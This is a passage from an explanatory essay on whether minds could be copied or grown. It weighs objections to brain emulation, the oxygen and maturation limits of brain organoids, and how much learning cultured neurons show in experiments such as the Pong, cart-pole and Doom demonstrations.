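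In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) questions whether anyone can copy a mind while understanding so little of the brain. He first objects that a map of the connections between neurons, called a connectome, leaves out neuromodulators. These are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that alter how neurons behave. They can silence an entire circuit or switch it on, and in the worm *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make people sleep or hallucinate, probably without changing a single connection.

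Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters with two unattractive options. They can accept that the mind depends on processes below the level of the neuron, in which case they must scan and understand far more than they hoped. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, on which experience requires the brain's biology, so software could have none. He claims only that this theory remains a serious possibility. If it is true, he argues, an emulation might be useless as well as unconscious. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a system without feelings might have no desires. On many accounts, a system without desires cannot have beliefs either.

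Sandberg and Bostrom propose to model neuromodulation as well as the brain's wiring. They consider it crucial and treat modelling it as a large but finite job. In 2008 researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and receptors with no known matching molecule suggested about 50 more. Modelling all of them would make emulation harder, and Mandelbaum is right that this weakens the claim that emulation is a quick route, but the model would still need far less detail than a copy of every molecule.

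His argument about motivation is less convincing. If a model reproduces how every cell responds to its inputs, it will send the signals that make its simulated body get up and work, whether or not it feels anything. It could fail only if the scan or the equations left out something that affects the cells. The biological theory gives reason to doubt only that an emulation would be conscious, and on that question it favours living tissue.

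### What a scan might miss

A scan of dead tissue could still lose something essential. Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) makes the most demanding version of this objection, that technicians would have to freeze a brain instantly and capture the position and state of every molecule. Futurismic (2011) raises a milder worry, that small inaccuracies in model neurons would snowball as they do in weather forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom cite some evidence that small disturbances can matter, an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it had sensed.

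An emulation probably doesn't need to capture every molecule to produce a working mind. People on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can still do most jobs, so brains seem to tolerate a fair amount of chemical error. An emulation also only has to do something the person might have done, which makes the weather comparison a weaker objection than it seems. A model that gets next month's forecast wrong can still produce believable weather. Errors that all push in the same direction are more dangerous. If a scan missed the same receptor in every cell, the mistakes would not cancel out, and the emulation might never wake up.

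Estimates of how much chemistry a scan must record vary widely. The discussion of the uploading "moonshot" suggests recording at least dozens of kinds of membrane protein and their densities across each cell, and Schons allows that modellers might need hundreds of molecular labels. If Seung is right about cell types, a scan that identified a neuron's type would supply much of this information indirectly. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing whether a scan records enough by scanning a circuit whose function researchers already know and seeing whether they can deduce that function from the images. A clear failure would be a serious setback for emulation but not for cultured tissue.

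## Growing tissue to the size and structure of a brain

Living neurons already contain the chemistry that a scan might miss. The tissue route's difficulty is growing enough of them and arranging them as they are in a brain. Today's organoids hold a few million cells at most, and they stop growing at a few millimetres because oxygen can't reach the middle. Solving the oxygen problem could allow much larger organoids, but their tissue would still be immature and lack a brain's long-range wiring.

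### From stem cells to joined organoids

Most methods for growing a brain organoid follow the order of events in an embryo, as *Modeling perinatal brain injury with human brain organoids* (2026) describes. The initial ball of stem cells resembles an embryo before its main tissue layers have formed. Researchers then block two chemical signals that would steer the cells towards other tissues, and the ball turns into early nervous tissue. A surrounding gel helps the cells line up in rings called rosettes, which look like cross-sections of the tube that becomes an embryo's brain and spinal cord. Stem cells in the rosettes produce neurons, which crawl outwards along the stem cells' long fibres and settle in rough layers, with later neurons moving past earlier ones as they do in a foetal cortex.

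The recipe leaves out some cells that a brain needs. Blood vessels and microglia, the brain's immune cells, develop from a different layer of the embryo, so steering cells towards nervous tissue mostly excludes them. Long cultures gain several kinds of neuron and supporting cell, but microglia-like cells appear only sometimes, according to *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* (2026). Supporting cells matter for learning because they help to prune unneeded synapses. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had reported an organoid with realistic numbers of supporting cells.

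*Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* (2026) explains that unguided organoids, which develop on their own, can form an irregular mixture of bits of retina, hippocampus, cortex and other regions. Guided organoids contain mainly one chosen region. When researchers fuse several of them into an assembloid, neurons send axons across the join. A connectoid instead links separate organoids through a bundle of axons.

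Both designs show that neurons from different regions can connect in a dish. Patel and colleagues treat them as a partial answer because no engineered network fully reproduces the way a brain groups its circuits into modules and arranges those modules in a hierarchy. Fusing two organoids also makes the tissue thicker, which starves the cells in the middle.

### The oxygen limit

Consider a ball of tissue with radius R in a dish of liquid. Oxygen enters through the surface, and cells use it up as it spreads inwards. If every cell consumes oxygen at a constant rate, the concentration at distance r from the centre settles at

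c(r) = C − Q(R² − r²)/6D.

C is the concentration at the surface, Q is the amount of oxygen that a given volume of tissue uses each second, and D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how readily oxygen spreads through the tissue. The concentration is lowest at the centre, where r = 0. Setting it to zero there gives the largest ball that oxygen can fully penetrate:

R = √(6DC/Q).

*Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue* (Bonart, Srinivasula and colleagues, 2026) gives suitable values. Oxygen spreads through tissue with D of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, and culture medium in an ordinary incubator holds about 0.2 moles of oxygen per cubic metre. The paper's example uses liver cells, which it groups with brain cells as heavy consumers of oxygen. At 200,000 cells per cubic millimetre, each using 10⁻¹⁶ moles per second, Q is 0.02 moles per cubic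 metre per second and R is 0.35 millimetres. At 250,000 cells per cubic millimetre, Q rises to 0.025 and R falls to 0.31 millimetres. Either ball holds a little over 30,000 cells.

Cells die before the oxygen runs out, so Bonart and colleagues require a minimum concentration throughout the tissue. They also let consumption fall as oxygen becomes scarce. Their model gives a maximum diameter of just under 0.6 millimetres. Using medium with as much dissolved oxygen as it can hold, five times the usual amount, raises this only to about 1.3 millimetres, because the radius grows with the square root of C. The simple formula implies that a ball the size of a human brain, with a radius of about 7 centimetres, would need medium with roughly 8,000 times as much oxygen as water can hold at body temperature and normal pressure. Diffusion models reviewed in *Mathematical Models of Organoid Cultures* (2019)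 suggest that oxygen limits an organoid's growth more than glucose does.

Organoids do grow wider than these limits, but their cores usually die. *An Efficient Organoid Cutting Method for Long-Term Culture and High-Throughput Analyses* (2025) reports organoids that grew to 6 to 8 millimetres in four to five months, with dead cells in the middle. If only the outer 0.3 millimetres survives, about 39% of a 4-millimetre organoid is alive, and about 24% of a 7-millimetre one. Measuring an organoid by its width therefore exaggerates how much working tissue it contains.

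*Cerebral Organoids* (2021), a review, does describe organoids of 5 to 6 millimetres with almost no dead tissue, grown in bioreactors that keep the liquid moving. Stirring keeps oxygen high at the surface, but to survive in ordinary medium, the cells in a solid ball 5 millimetres wide would still have to use about a fiftieth as much oxygen as those in Bonart's example. Cavities or thinly spread cells might explain the result. The review also notes that neurons in mature organoids lie only near the edge.

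### Slices, channels and blood vessels

The simplest way round the limit is to cut the tissue. Regular cutting brings fresh medium to cells that would otherwise be deep inside, and it lets researchers discard pieces that are mostly dead. *Stem cell derived neural organoid approaches for neurological diseases* reports that slices resting on a membrane between liquid and air have grown bundles of axons that produce a functional output. But slicing damages the three-dimensional structure, as *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* (2026) points out. Slices must also stay thin to survive, so cutting can prolong a culture's life but can't produce a bigger brain.

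Engineers could instead build channels through the tissue and pump medium along them. Bonart and colleagues simulated a block with channels 0.1 millimetres wide along the edges of a grid of cubes, each 0.5 millimetres on a side. In ordinary medium, oxygen in the middle of each cube stayed just above the danger level. The channels took up between a fifth and a third of the volume, but fully oxygenated medium would reduce that to less than a sixteenth.

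A block with the volume of a human brain would contain about 11 million such cubes, and every one would need a steady flow. Air bubbles often block narrow channels. When the team simulated a blockage, part of the nearby tissue ran short of oxygen, though repeating the blockage in every cube overstated the harm. Cross-channels can carry medium around a blockage, but the medium then moves more slowly and loses more of its oxygen on the way. Pumping harder raises the pressure and can force liquid through the tissue. These results are calculations for blocks of a few millimetres to centimetres over several days, and the team did not grow any tissue to test them.

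Blood vessels would be a more natural solution. Researchers can mix in endothelial cells, which line vessels, or switch on a gene that turns some of the organoid's own cells into them. *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit* (Fumadó Navarro, Crilly and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a network reduced cell death in the organoid's core. However, *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury* (2026), a review of spinal cord organoids, calls both methods proofs of concept. The networks still form at random, and nobody has reliably connected them to an outside pump that would move fluid through them.

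New microvessels also grow slowly, at about 5 micrometres an hour. At that speed they would take 17 days to reach the centre of a 4-millimetre organoid and more than a year and a half to reach that of a brain-sized block. Inner cells would die long before then unless the vessels grew along with the tissue, as they do in an embryo. Bonart and colleagues suggest combining manufactured channels, which would carry medium most of the way, with natural capillaries that branch off them. This seems the most plausible plan for large pieces of tissue, since the channels could work from the first day.

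The most successful method so far is to transplant the organoid into an animal. *The role of endothelial-derived factors in neural tube development* describes experiments in which the host's blood vessels grew into transplanted organoids that already had vessel cells, and blood flowed through them. These organoids survived for 30 days, whereas those without vessel cells became undetectable between 10 and 30 days after surgery. The experiments show that human organoids can use a blood supply, but the blood came from a rodent, whose skull is too small to hold a human-sized brain.

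Channels might also keep the tissue alive but leave it badly formed. In developing rodents, blood vessels influence which types of cell form and where neurons move, according to *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (2026). A plastic tube would supply oxygen but not the signals that guide this development.

### Five million neurons and 86 billion

An organoid with 5 million neurons would have more than twice as many cells as Arlotta's largest, but a human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons as that. If the Johns Hopkins group reached its target of 10 million cells, a human brain would still have at least 8,600 times as many neurons as the organoid.

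The 17,000-fold gap is only about 14 doublings, and tissue of the same density would have to be only 26 times wider in each direction to close it. The cells are also cheap. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) cites costs as low as €0.36 to grow an organoid of about 100,000 cells and €0.66 to keep it for a year. At those prices, a laboratory could grow 86 billion cells for about €310,000 and maintain them for about €570,000 a year.

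The result would be 860,000 separate organoids, and nobody knows how to join them into one working brain. Producing the cells is therefore probably not the obstacle for the tissue route. Growth in neurons per dish would be a poor measure of its progress unless the neurons formed one living, connected piece of tissue.

### Size without structure

"Whatever else they are, they aren't brains," Stanford law professor Hank Greely says of organoids in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026). He mentions their size but thinks their architecture matters more, because each is only a part of the whole, as a stairwell is part of a skyscraper. By that reasoning, growing an organoid larger would not add the missing parts.

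The layers of a cortical organoid form in roughly the right order, but a mature cortex also needs neurons in each layer to connect to particular targets elsewhere, such as the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. A single-region organoid lacks those targets. Assembloids can add them a few at a time, but a researcher has to choose each one.

Long-range wiring depends on both size and layout. By the Johns Hopkins group's figures, the human brain has about 850,000 kilometres of axons and dendrites, or roughly a centimetre per neuron. Some axons run for several centimetres, farther than the width of any organoid. In an embryo, the first axons cross the brain while it is still tiny, and the connections stretch as it grows. A laboratory that grew large blocks of tissue and then joined them would have to guide axons over much greater distances. It might do better to establish the whole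 layout in miniature and then enlarge it, but the tissue would need working blood vessels throughout.

An organoid also develops without sensory input. In Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*, Arlotta said that this, along with the lack of blood vessels and large-scale architecture, probably limits how far her organoids can mature.

Venkatesan, Werner and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Cell type-agnostic transcriptomic signatures enable uniform comparisons of neural maturation*. They trained a statistical model on 2.8 million cells from developing human brains to estimate a cell's age from the activity of 462 genes, with a typical error of under three weeks. In cortical organoids, the estimated age stopped rising after five to six months in culture. This may have been because the training data lacked older cells, so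 the team added data from people up to adulthood, but the plateau remained. With the added data, only organoids in rats' brains looked much older; their median estimate rose to 77 weeks after conception, equivalent to a baby of about nine months.

Something about growing in a dish therefore seems to limit how far the cells mature. The transplants gained a blood supply, chemical signals and connections to a working brain all at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered. If blood was enough, better perfusion would solve much of the maturity problem as well as the size problem, but if the cells needed input from a body, engineers would have to provide that too.

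Batches also differ. Organoids from the same protocol tend to have similar proportions of cell types, according to *Old enough to be a model?* (2026), but their maturity is less consistent. Across 24 sets of organoids, Venkatesan and colleagues measured how closely age-related genes rose and fell together, and scores ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.75. The team that developed the cutting method found that 18 to 38% of its organoids were largely dead. Researchers can discard failed organoids because each costs less than a euro, but with a single brain-sized culture that takes years to grow, one failure could end the project.

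### Maturing at a human pace

Human neural tissue develops slowly in a dish, as it does in the womb. Most protocols produce cells like those of a foetal cortex in the second trimester, but exact comparisons have been inconsistent. *Opportunities and challenges in studying non-coding RNAs using neural organoid models* (2026) cites one comparison that matched three-month-old organoids to a foetus 11 weeks after conception, and another that matched slightly younger organoids to 19 to 24 weeks. By Venkatesan and colleagues' measure, organoid cells matured at about two-thirds of the pace of cells in a human foetus. Mouse cells matured about ten times as fast as human ones.

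Arlotta's team has kept some organoids alive for seven years, the longest so far. The team described the first five years in Nature in August 2026. Harvard University says five years was already three times the previous record. Chemical tags on the cells' DNA kept changing at the same pace as in a human brain, so a clock based on real brain samples could predict an organoid's age.

The number of neurons, however, began to fall at around one year. Arlotta told The Transmitter that "the neurons were suffering" while the organoid as a whole matured (*Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*). Her team then moved a new set of organoids to a medium that allows neurons to fire more, with less glucose and more natural salt levels. At one year these organoids had more neurons, more mature synapses and stronger network activity than those in the usual medium, and they were still firing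 in bursts at two years.

This may partly explain why Venkatesan and colleagues found a plateau and Arlotta's team didn't. Many of the organoids in the earlier analysis probably grew in conditions that wore their neurons out. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who co-wrote *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, adds that gene activity doesn't always show which proteins a cell makes, so even the five-year-old cells may be less mature than they look.

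Cultured brain tissue has survived for seven years, which answers one objection to the tissue route, that such tissue must die within months. But according to Talavera and Ulmann, the organoids used for computing live about 100 days to 15 months or more, well short of the roughly 18 years a tissue mind might need for its education.

The tissue's slow development also slows research. A team that changes its recipe to improve five-year-old tissue has to wait five years to see whether the change worked. It could test many versions in parallel, but only a handful one after another in a career. Muotri calls waiting that long impractical, and Arlotta wants to shorten the wait.

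An experiment by Arlotta's team suggests a way to speed up development. The team mixed stem cells from nine-month-old organoids with stem cells from 15-day-old ones. The older cells skipped the early stages and within two weeks produced types of cell that normally appear at two months. If stem cells retain their stage of development, laboratories might be able to store old ones and start new tissue from an advanced stage. Mature cells would then appear sooner, but they would still have to form circuits. Arlotta also asks whether faster development would produce "the same brain or a different brain with different features".

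### Rules on growing human neural tissue

Current rules do little to slow the tissue route. Talavera and Ulmann report that no law in the United States or Germany bans research on human brain organoids, although laboratories must follow guidelines on human stem cells. Since 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions adopt, has let researchers grow organoids in a dish without specialised ethics review. It warned, however, that longer-lived or joined organoids might raise new issues.

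Pressure for stricter rules is growing. In an editorial on 8 April 2026, Nature argued that brain organoids were a transformative technology in urgent need of regulation, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a site whose articles are written by a language model. One of the editorial's concerns was transplanting human organoids into animal brains. Restrictions on such transplants would affect the method that has done most to supply organoids with blood and help them mature.

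A month later, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published *Neural organoids* (2026). The council sees an "immediate governance gap" in Britain and wants to know whether the public thinks some research should be off limits. It also recommends that institutions update their consent policies to tell donors that their cells might be used in neural organoids, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*. New consent rules could make some existing cells unavailable for computing, but laboratories could recruit new donors. Collins's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* reports that scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society who met at Asilomar in California in 2025 have also laid the groundwork for monitoring the field worldwide.

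Serious restrictions would probably come later. Arlotta says scientists consider it "highly, highly, highly unlikely" that today's organoids are even faintly conscious, but she expects to re-examine the question as they become more complex. Talavera and Ulmann think evidence of consciousness could lead to rules that slow or halt the work, and perhaps to a complete ban on computers made from organoids. Companies that sell small cultures might escape such rules if regulators set a threshold based on size or complexity. A laboratory trying to grow a mind could not escape them, because the case for stopping it would grow stronger as it came closer to succeeding.

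## Teaching grown tissue and reading its answers

A large, mature piece of brain tissue would still know nothing, so researchers would have to teach it. Small cultures can already improve at simple games within minutes, but the improvement fades quickly. In some well-known demonstrations, software did part or perhaps most of the learning.

Such experiments go back more than 20 years. *Emerging brain organoids* describes Shahaf and Marom's report that cultures of rat cortical neurons learned to give an expected response to slow, localised electrical pulses. Other teams then connected cultures to simulated bodies and vehicles. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes a culture that controlled a simulated animal while receiving electrical feedback from the animal's surroundings. Another culture kept a simulated aircraft's pitch and roll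 steady.

### One turn of the loop

DishBrain, the system in which Kagan and colleagues had cultured neurons play Pong, is the best documented example of a closed loop. One turn of it works as follows:

1. Software codes the state of the game as stimulation. Eight electrodes stand for positions of the ball relative to the paddle, and the one that matches the ball's position sends pulses. It pulses 4 times a second when the ball is at the far wall and up to 40 times a second as the ball nears the paddle.
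2. The neurons respond. The team kept these pulses weak enough that they would not force every nearby cell to fire, so the response also depends on what the network was already doing.
3. Other electrodes read the response. They sample the voltage 20,000 times a second, and software counts a spike whenever the voltage rises far enough above the background noise.
4. Software turns the spikes into an action. Every 10 milliseconds it compares the activity of two "motor regions" that the researchers marked out in advance. More activity in one moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
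5. Feedback follows. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulse together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells receive four seconds of stronger pulses at random places and times, then a pause, and the ball restarts in a random direction.

The software does very little decoding. Its only adjustable weights scale the activity of the two motor regions towards the same level, because otherwise a culture that was more active on one side would push the paddle to the edge and leave it there.

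The chip has 26,400 electrodes, and each culture had about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. The equipment could record from only 1,024 electrodes at a time and separately control only eight for stimulation. That is one recording electrode for every 800 to 1,000 cells and one stimulating electrode for every 100,000 to 125,000. Of the recording electrodes, 626 were in the sensory area, so only the other 398 could affect the paddle.

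At the same density, a culture with as many neurons as a human brain would need roughly 700,000 electrodes for stimulation and 90 million for recording. These would also have to be spread through the tissue, because a flat chip touches only the surface cells of a thick piece.

### How much the Pong cultures learned

The main DishBrain experiment consisted of 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Nine mouse cultures and 11 human ones played 239 of them. The rest were controls, in which the paddle followed signals from a chip with no cells, from living cultures that received no stimulation, or from computer-generated random noise.

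Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Only the cultures that received information about the game made their rallies longer, and by the later period they outperformed all the controls. For the human cultures, the test statistic implies an average gain of about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions. Mouse cultures gained somewhat less. The human result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treats 138 sessions as independent although they came from only 11 cultures.

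The cultures were still poor players. The human cells started out worse than the controls, so part of their gain only made up for a bad start. Even in the later period, they didn't have significantly more rallies of over three hits than the empty chip or the unstimulated cultures, though they had more than the random player. The human cells slightly outperformed the mouse cells on average. The paper tentatively suggests that this might reflect a difference between species, but the mouse cells came straight from embryos and were ready in about 10 days, while many of the human cells had grown from stem cells over months.

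The paper rules out several simpler explanations. The random player moved its paddle more than the cultures did without benefit, so extra movement can't account for the cultures' improvement. Cells that don't produce electrical activity showed no learning either. In early tests, some controls seemed to play well, and the team suspected that the chip was recording its own stimulation as neural activity. The team therefore replaced its first filter with one that ignored the motor readings whenever the system sent a pulse.

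A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether feedback mattered. One group of cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. A second group received silent feedback, meaning that the software stopped all stimulation for a while after a miss and then restarted the ball. A third group received no feedback. After a miss, the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued, while the cultures still received the ball's position. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time. Those with silent feedback outperformed those with none, but by a smaller margin than the cultures with the usual feedback did.

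Kagan and colleagues interpret this through the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. The theory defines "surprise" as −log p, where p is the probability that the system's internal model gives to an input, so less probable inputs are more surprising. A culture can reduce surprise by changing its model or by changing the input it receives. Because a miss brings random noise and a hit brings a regular pulse, the theory predicts that the cells will tend towards activity that produces hits.

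The results fit this theory only loosely. Activity inside the cultures became even more disordered after silent feedback than after noise, yet the cultures with silent feedback learned less. The paper accepts that minimising average surprise may be too simple an account. It also offers a more ordinary explanation, that regular pulses strengthen the connections the cells have just used and random pulses disrupt them. That would explain the result without assuming that the neurons have a model of the game.

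A better control would give one culture the feedback that another culture's activity had produced. Both would receive identical stimulation, but only one would influence it. Kagan and colleagues suggest future tests along these lines and admit that stimulation patterns differed between their own conditions. Without such a test, some of the improvement could come from the kind of stimulation the cells received rather than from their influence over it.

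### Balancing a pole with mouse organoids

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave three-dimensional tissue grown from mouse stem cells a harder problem, which was to keep a hinged pole upright on a virtual cart by moving the cart left or right. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* explains that small errors grow quickly, so the controller has to keep correcting them.

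These organoids received a training signal as well as information about the pole. A reinforcement learning program chose which neurons to stimulate based on how performance changed. Robbins compared the program to an artificial coach. For comparison, some organoids received the same kind of signal at randomly chosen neurons, and others received no training signal.

ScienceAlert reports that organoids trained with the adaptive program reached proficiency in 46% of training cycles, compared with 4.4% for random training and 2.3% for no training. UC Santa Cruz, where the team works, gives 4.5% for random training. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* describes 15-minute sessions and a 20-second threshold, so the 46% is the share of cycles that met a standard, not the share of time the pole stayed up.

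The University of California's technology licensing page *Organoid Training System and Methods* reports that the adaptive program produced a rate above 45% with continuous training but only 23% with training in cycles. The page reports improvement in most of the organoids. The lower figure would make sense if the cycles included long rests, because the organoids had to learn the task again after a 45-minute break. Robbins describes the effect as short-term learning, according to the news agency UNB.

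The large gap between adaptive and random training shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not how the program succeeded. It may have strengthened useful pathways in the organoid, or it may have found pulses that briefly pushed the tissue into a helpful state. Testing an organoid a minute or two after switching the program off would help to distinguish these explanations. The 45-minute test shows only that whatever changed had gone by then.

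The team also treated the organoids with two drugs, NBQX and APV, which abolished the learning, according to a figure in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026). These drugs block receptors for glutamate, the main chemical that cortical neurons use to excite one another. The result is good evidence that the software could not balance the pole without working synapses. It is weaker evidence that the synapses changed, because blocking both kinds of receptor may have stopped the neurons from passing signals at all. APV alone would be a more specific test, because the receptor it blocks helps to trigger lasting changes in synapses but carries less of their ordinary signaling.

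Haussler told Science News that the organoids lack a dopamine signal, which in an animal helps mark which actions turned out well. The reinforcement learning program partly replaced that signal from outside, which may be why the organoids could learn the task without dopamine.

### When only the readout learns

Some tasks don't require the tissue to learn. In reservoir computing, researchers send signals into a complicated system, called the reservoir, record its responses and train only a simple program that interprets them. The reservoir can be a simulated network or a piece of living tissue.

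Suppose that u(t) is the input at time t and x(t) is the reservoir's state, for instance the number of spikes at each electrode. The state changes according to

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Researchers neither know the rule f nor try to change it. They compute an output from a weighted sum of the recordings,

y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t),

and choose the weights w that bring y closest to the right answers on a set of examples. This is ordinary linear regression, so a computer can do it in moments.

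A small example shows how the reservoir helps. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a and b gives the right output for all four combinations. But if a neuron in the tissue happens to fire only when both inputs are 1, its activity equals ab, and the readout a + b − 2ab is always right. The tissue helps by combining the inputs, even though it combined them in the same way before training.

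Brainoware (2023) applied this method to human brain organoids on a dense electrode array. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes how researchers used it to recognize speech and predict the output of a nonlinear equation. A computational readout layer interpreted the organoid's responses. An organoid might also change during such an experiment, but researchers can't infer this from improved accuracy unless they hold the readout fixed.

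In a more recent project, Ben Ward-Cherrier's team at the University of Bristol taught a system that used brain organoids to read Braille. The team turned the spatial pattern of each letter into electrical pulses and identified characters with 83% accuracy, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. The organoids belong to FinalSpark, whose Neuroplatform gives researchers remote access to 16 human brain organoids around the clock, according to the review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. The platform supplies the electrodes, the plumbing that feeds the tissue, and cameras to check its condition.

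That is an achievement in communicating with tissue, but each letter already had its own pulses before it reached the organoid. A program reading those pulses directly could presumably tell the letters apart, and passing a signal through tissue can't add information about which letter it was. The organoid would be useful if it made the letters easier to separate, used less power or improved with practice. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* argues that the tissue, electronics and software must work as one system before organoids can process information purposefully. That seems right, but it makes it harder to tell how much each part contributes.

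### Who learned to play Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character wandered corridors, met enemies and fired at them, but was clumsy and died often. According to HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play*, Sean Cole, an outside programmer, connected the game to the company's CL1 in about a week through its Python interface. The technical account is the code and documentation Cole published.

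Cole's system uses far more software than DishBrain. A neural network called the encoder uses the state of the game to set which channels to stimulate, how strongly and how often. The neurons respond with spikes, which a second program, the decoder, converts into moves. Software adjusts both programs with a standard reinforcement learning method. According to the training guide for DOOM Neuron, the method collects 2,048 steps of play and estimates which choices did better than expected. It then makes those choices more likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

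Nobody has equations for these particular neurons, so the software cannot calculate how a slightly different pulse would change their response. Instead, the encoder tries different pulses and gradually favours those that tend to be followed by higher scores. It could therefore work out the right move itself and learn to send it through the neurons as a recognisable pattern, in which case the neurons would do little more than relay the move, and would do so unreliably.

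The decoder can similarly begin to determine the moves itself. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Cole's warning that it "tends to start becoming a policy head". For the video, Cole used a simpler decoder that takes a weighted sum of the spikes. He also removed its bias term, which could favour certain moves even when no neuron fired.

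Cole thinks the cells are learning. He reports in his *doom-neuron* notes that the system learned nothing when he replaced their spikes with random values or zeros. This shows that information reached the decoder through the neurons. But the result would have been the same if the neurons had passed signals on in the same way throughout, without learning anything themselves.

In Cole's other, more relevant test, he froze the encoder's weights and rewards still improved, according to the DOOM Neuron documentation. For this to show learning by the cells, the decoder would have to be frozen too. Cole comments in the code that a trainable encoder is probably needed for reasonable results, particularly with the simple decoder, which suggests that software matters a great deal.

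Two further comparisons could help settle whether the neurons are learning. Researchers could replace them with a simulated network that responds in complex ways but cannot change, then train the encoder and decoder as before. If the living cells did no better than this network, there would be little reason to think they had learned. Researchers could also freeze all the software and let the cells continue to play, first with real feedback and then with feedback from another player's game. On present evidence, the Doom experiment is a weaker demonstration of learning by neurons than the Pong experiment, although Doom is the more complicated game.

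### Learning from fewer examples

Supporters often argue that living neurons need less experience to learn than artificial ones. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* tests this by comparing DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large artificial neural networks. The study uses both human and mouse cells, so a good result would not depend on one source of tissue.

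"Sample efficiency" means how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. It makes sense to compare cultures and programs over the same amount of play, but DishBrain's sessions lasted only 20 minutes, and its cultures seemed to relearn the game each time. The comparison therefore covers only the earliest stage of learning, when a deep network that starts from random values is likely to be at its worst. A program can keep improving with more games, which it can play much faster than real time, but nobody has shown that a culture can keep improving from one day to the next.

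DishBrain's version of Pong is also unusually easy. The eight electrodes already give the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the culture has only two actions. A list assigning "up" or "down" to each electrode would be enough to follow the ball, and a very simple learning program could probably learn that list within a few rallies. Deep networks are designed for problems with far more possible situations, so beating one here is weak evidence that neurons learn more efficiently than software in general.

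To show that cultured tissue can learn from few examples, as animals do, researchers would have to choose a problem that a small program can't solve quickly, give the tissue and the program the same inputs, and train both until neither was improving.

### "Sentience", "training" and "brain"

The DishBrain paper claimed in its title that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", and many neuroscientists objected. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers challenged the paper's main claim, that a single layer of cortical neurons could display intelligent and sentient behaviour. They considered scientists' negative reaction legitimate, in contrast to the enthusiastic press coverage.

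Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". In the theory they use, "surprise" and "belief" are names for quantities in equations, and they had defined sentience just as narrowly, as responsiveness to sensory impressions. They denied trying to create a media stir and noted that other scientists had had access to a preprint since 2021. They conceded that their introduction had left out relevant earlier work and suggested that papers in the field include glossaries.

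Their definition is clear, but it doesn't justify the title. Most people take "sentience" to mean the ability to feel, and few readers of a headline will look up the paper's definition. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog similarly explains that the word attracted attention because of its ordinary meaning, while the researchers meant something technical that only specialists would understand. Kagan has since helped to promote a shared vocabulary, and *Towards a Nomenclature Consensus* acknowledges that terms in this field can carry moral implications, especially while the nature of the things they describe is uncertain.

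Critics also questioned whether the cells were playing a game. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' site, argued that Pong was only a metaphor for the stimulation and the response, and that researchers could have depicted the same signals as hundreds of other things. This is true, and it is a good reason not to assume that the neurons understood the game, but the finding that their activity changed when it had consequences still stands. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the work was interesting and important, but she described the results as "simple" circuit responses, far from science-fiction intelligence.

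The word "training" can be confusing because it refers to different things in different experiments. In conventional AI, training changes the numbers inside a network until its answers improve. Nobody can set a living synapse this way, so the DishBrain team could only give the cells feedback and hope that their connections would adjust. In Brainoware the readout was trained, and in Doom the encoder and decoder were. A headline saying that researchers "trained a mini-brain" could describe any of these experiments, and the field's naming rules discourage the term "mini-brain".

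Some leading organoid researchers fear that such language will damage the field. STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025) reported that participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting worried about a public backlash against the term and the claims of biocomputing firms. Sergiu Paşca told The New York Times that the publicity had "gone way ahead of what's been done". The newspaper gave the example of Biological Black Box, a Baltimore company that claims to be building "a new computing life form".

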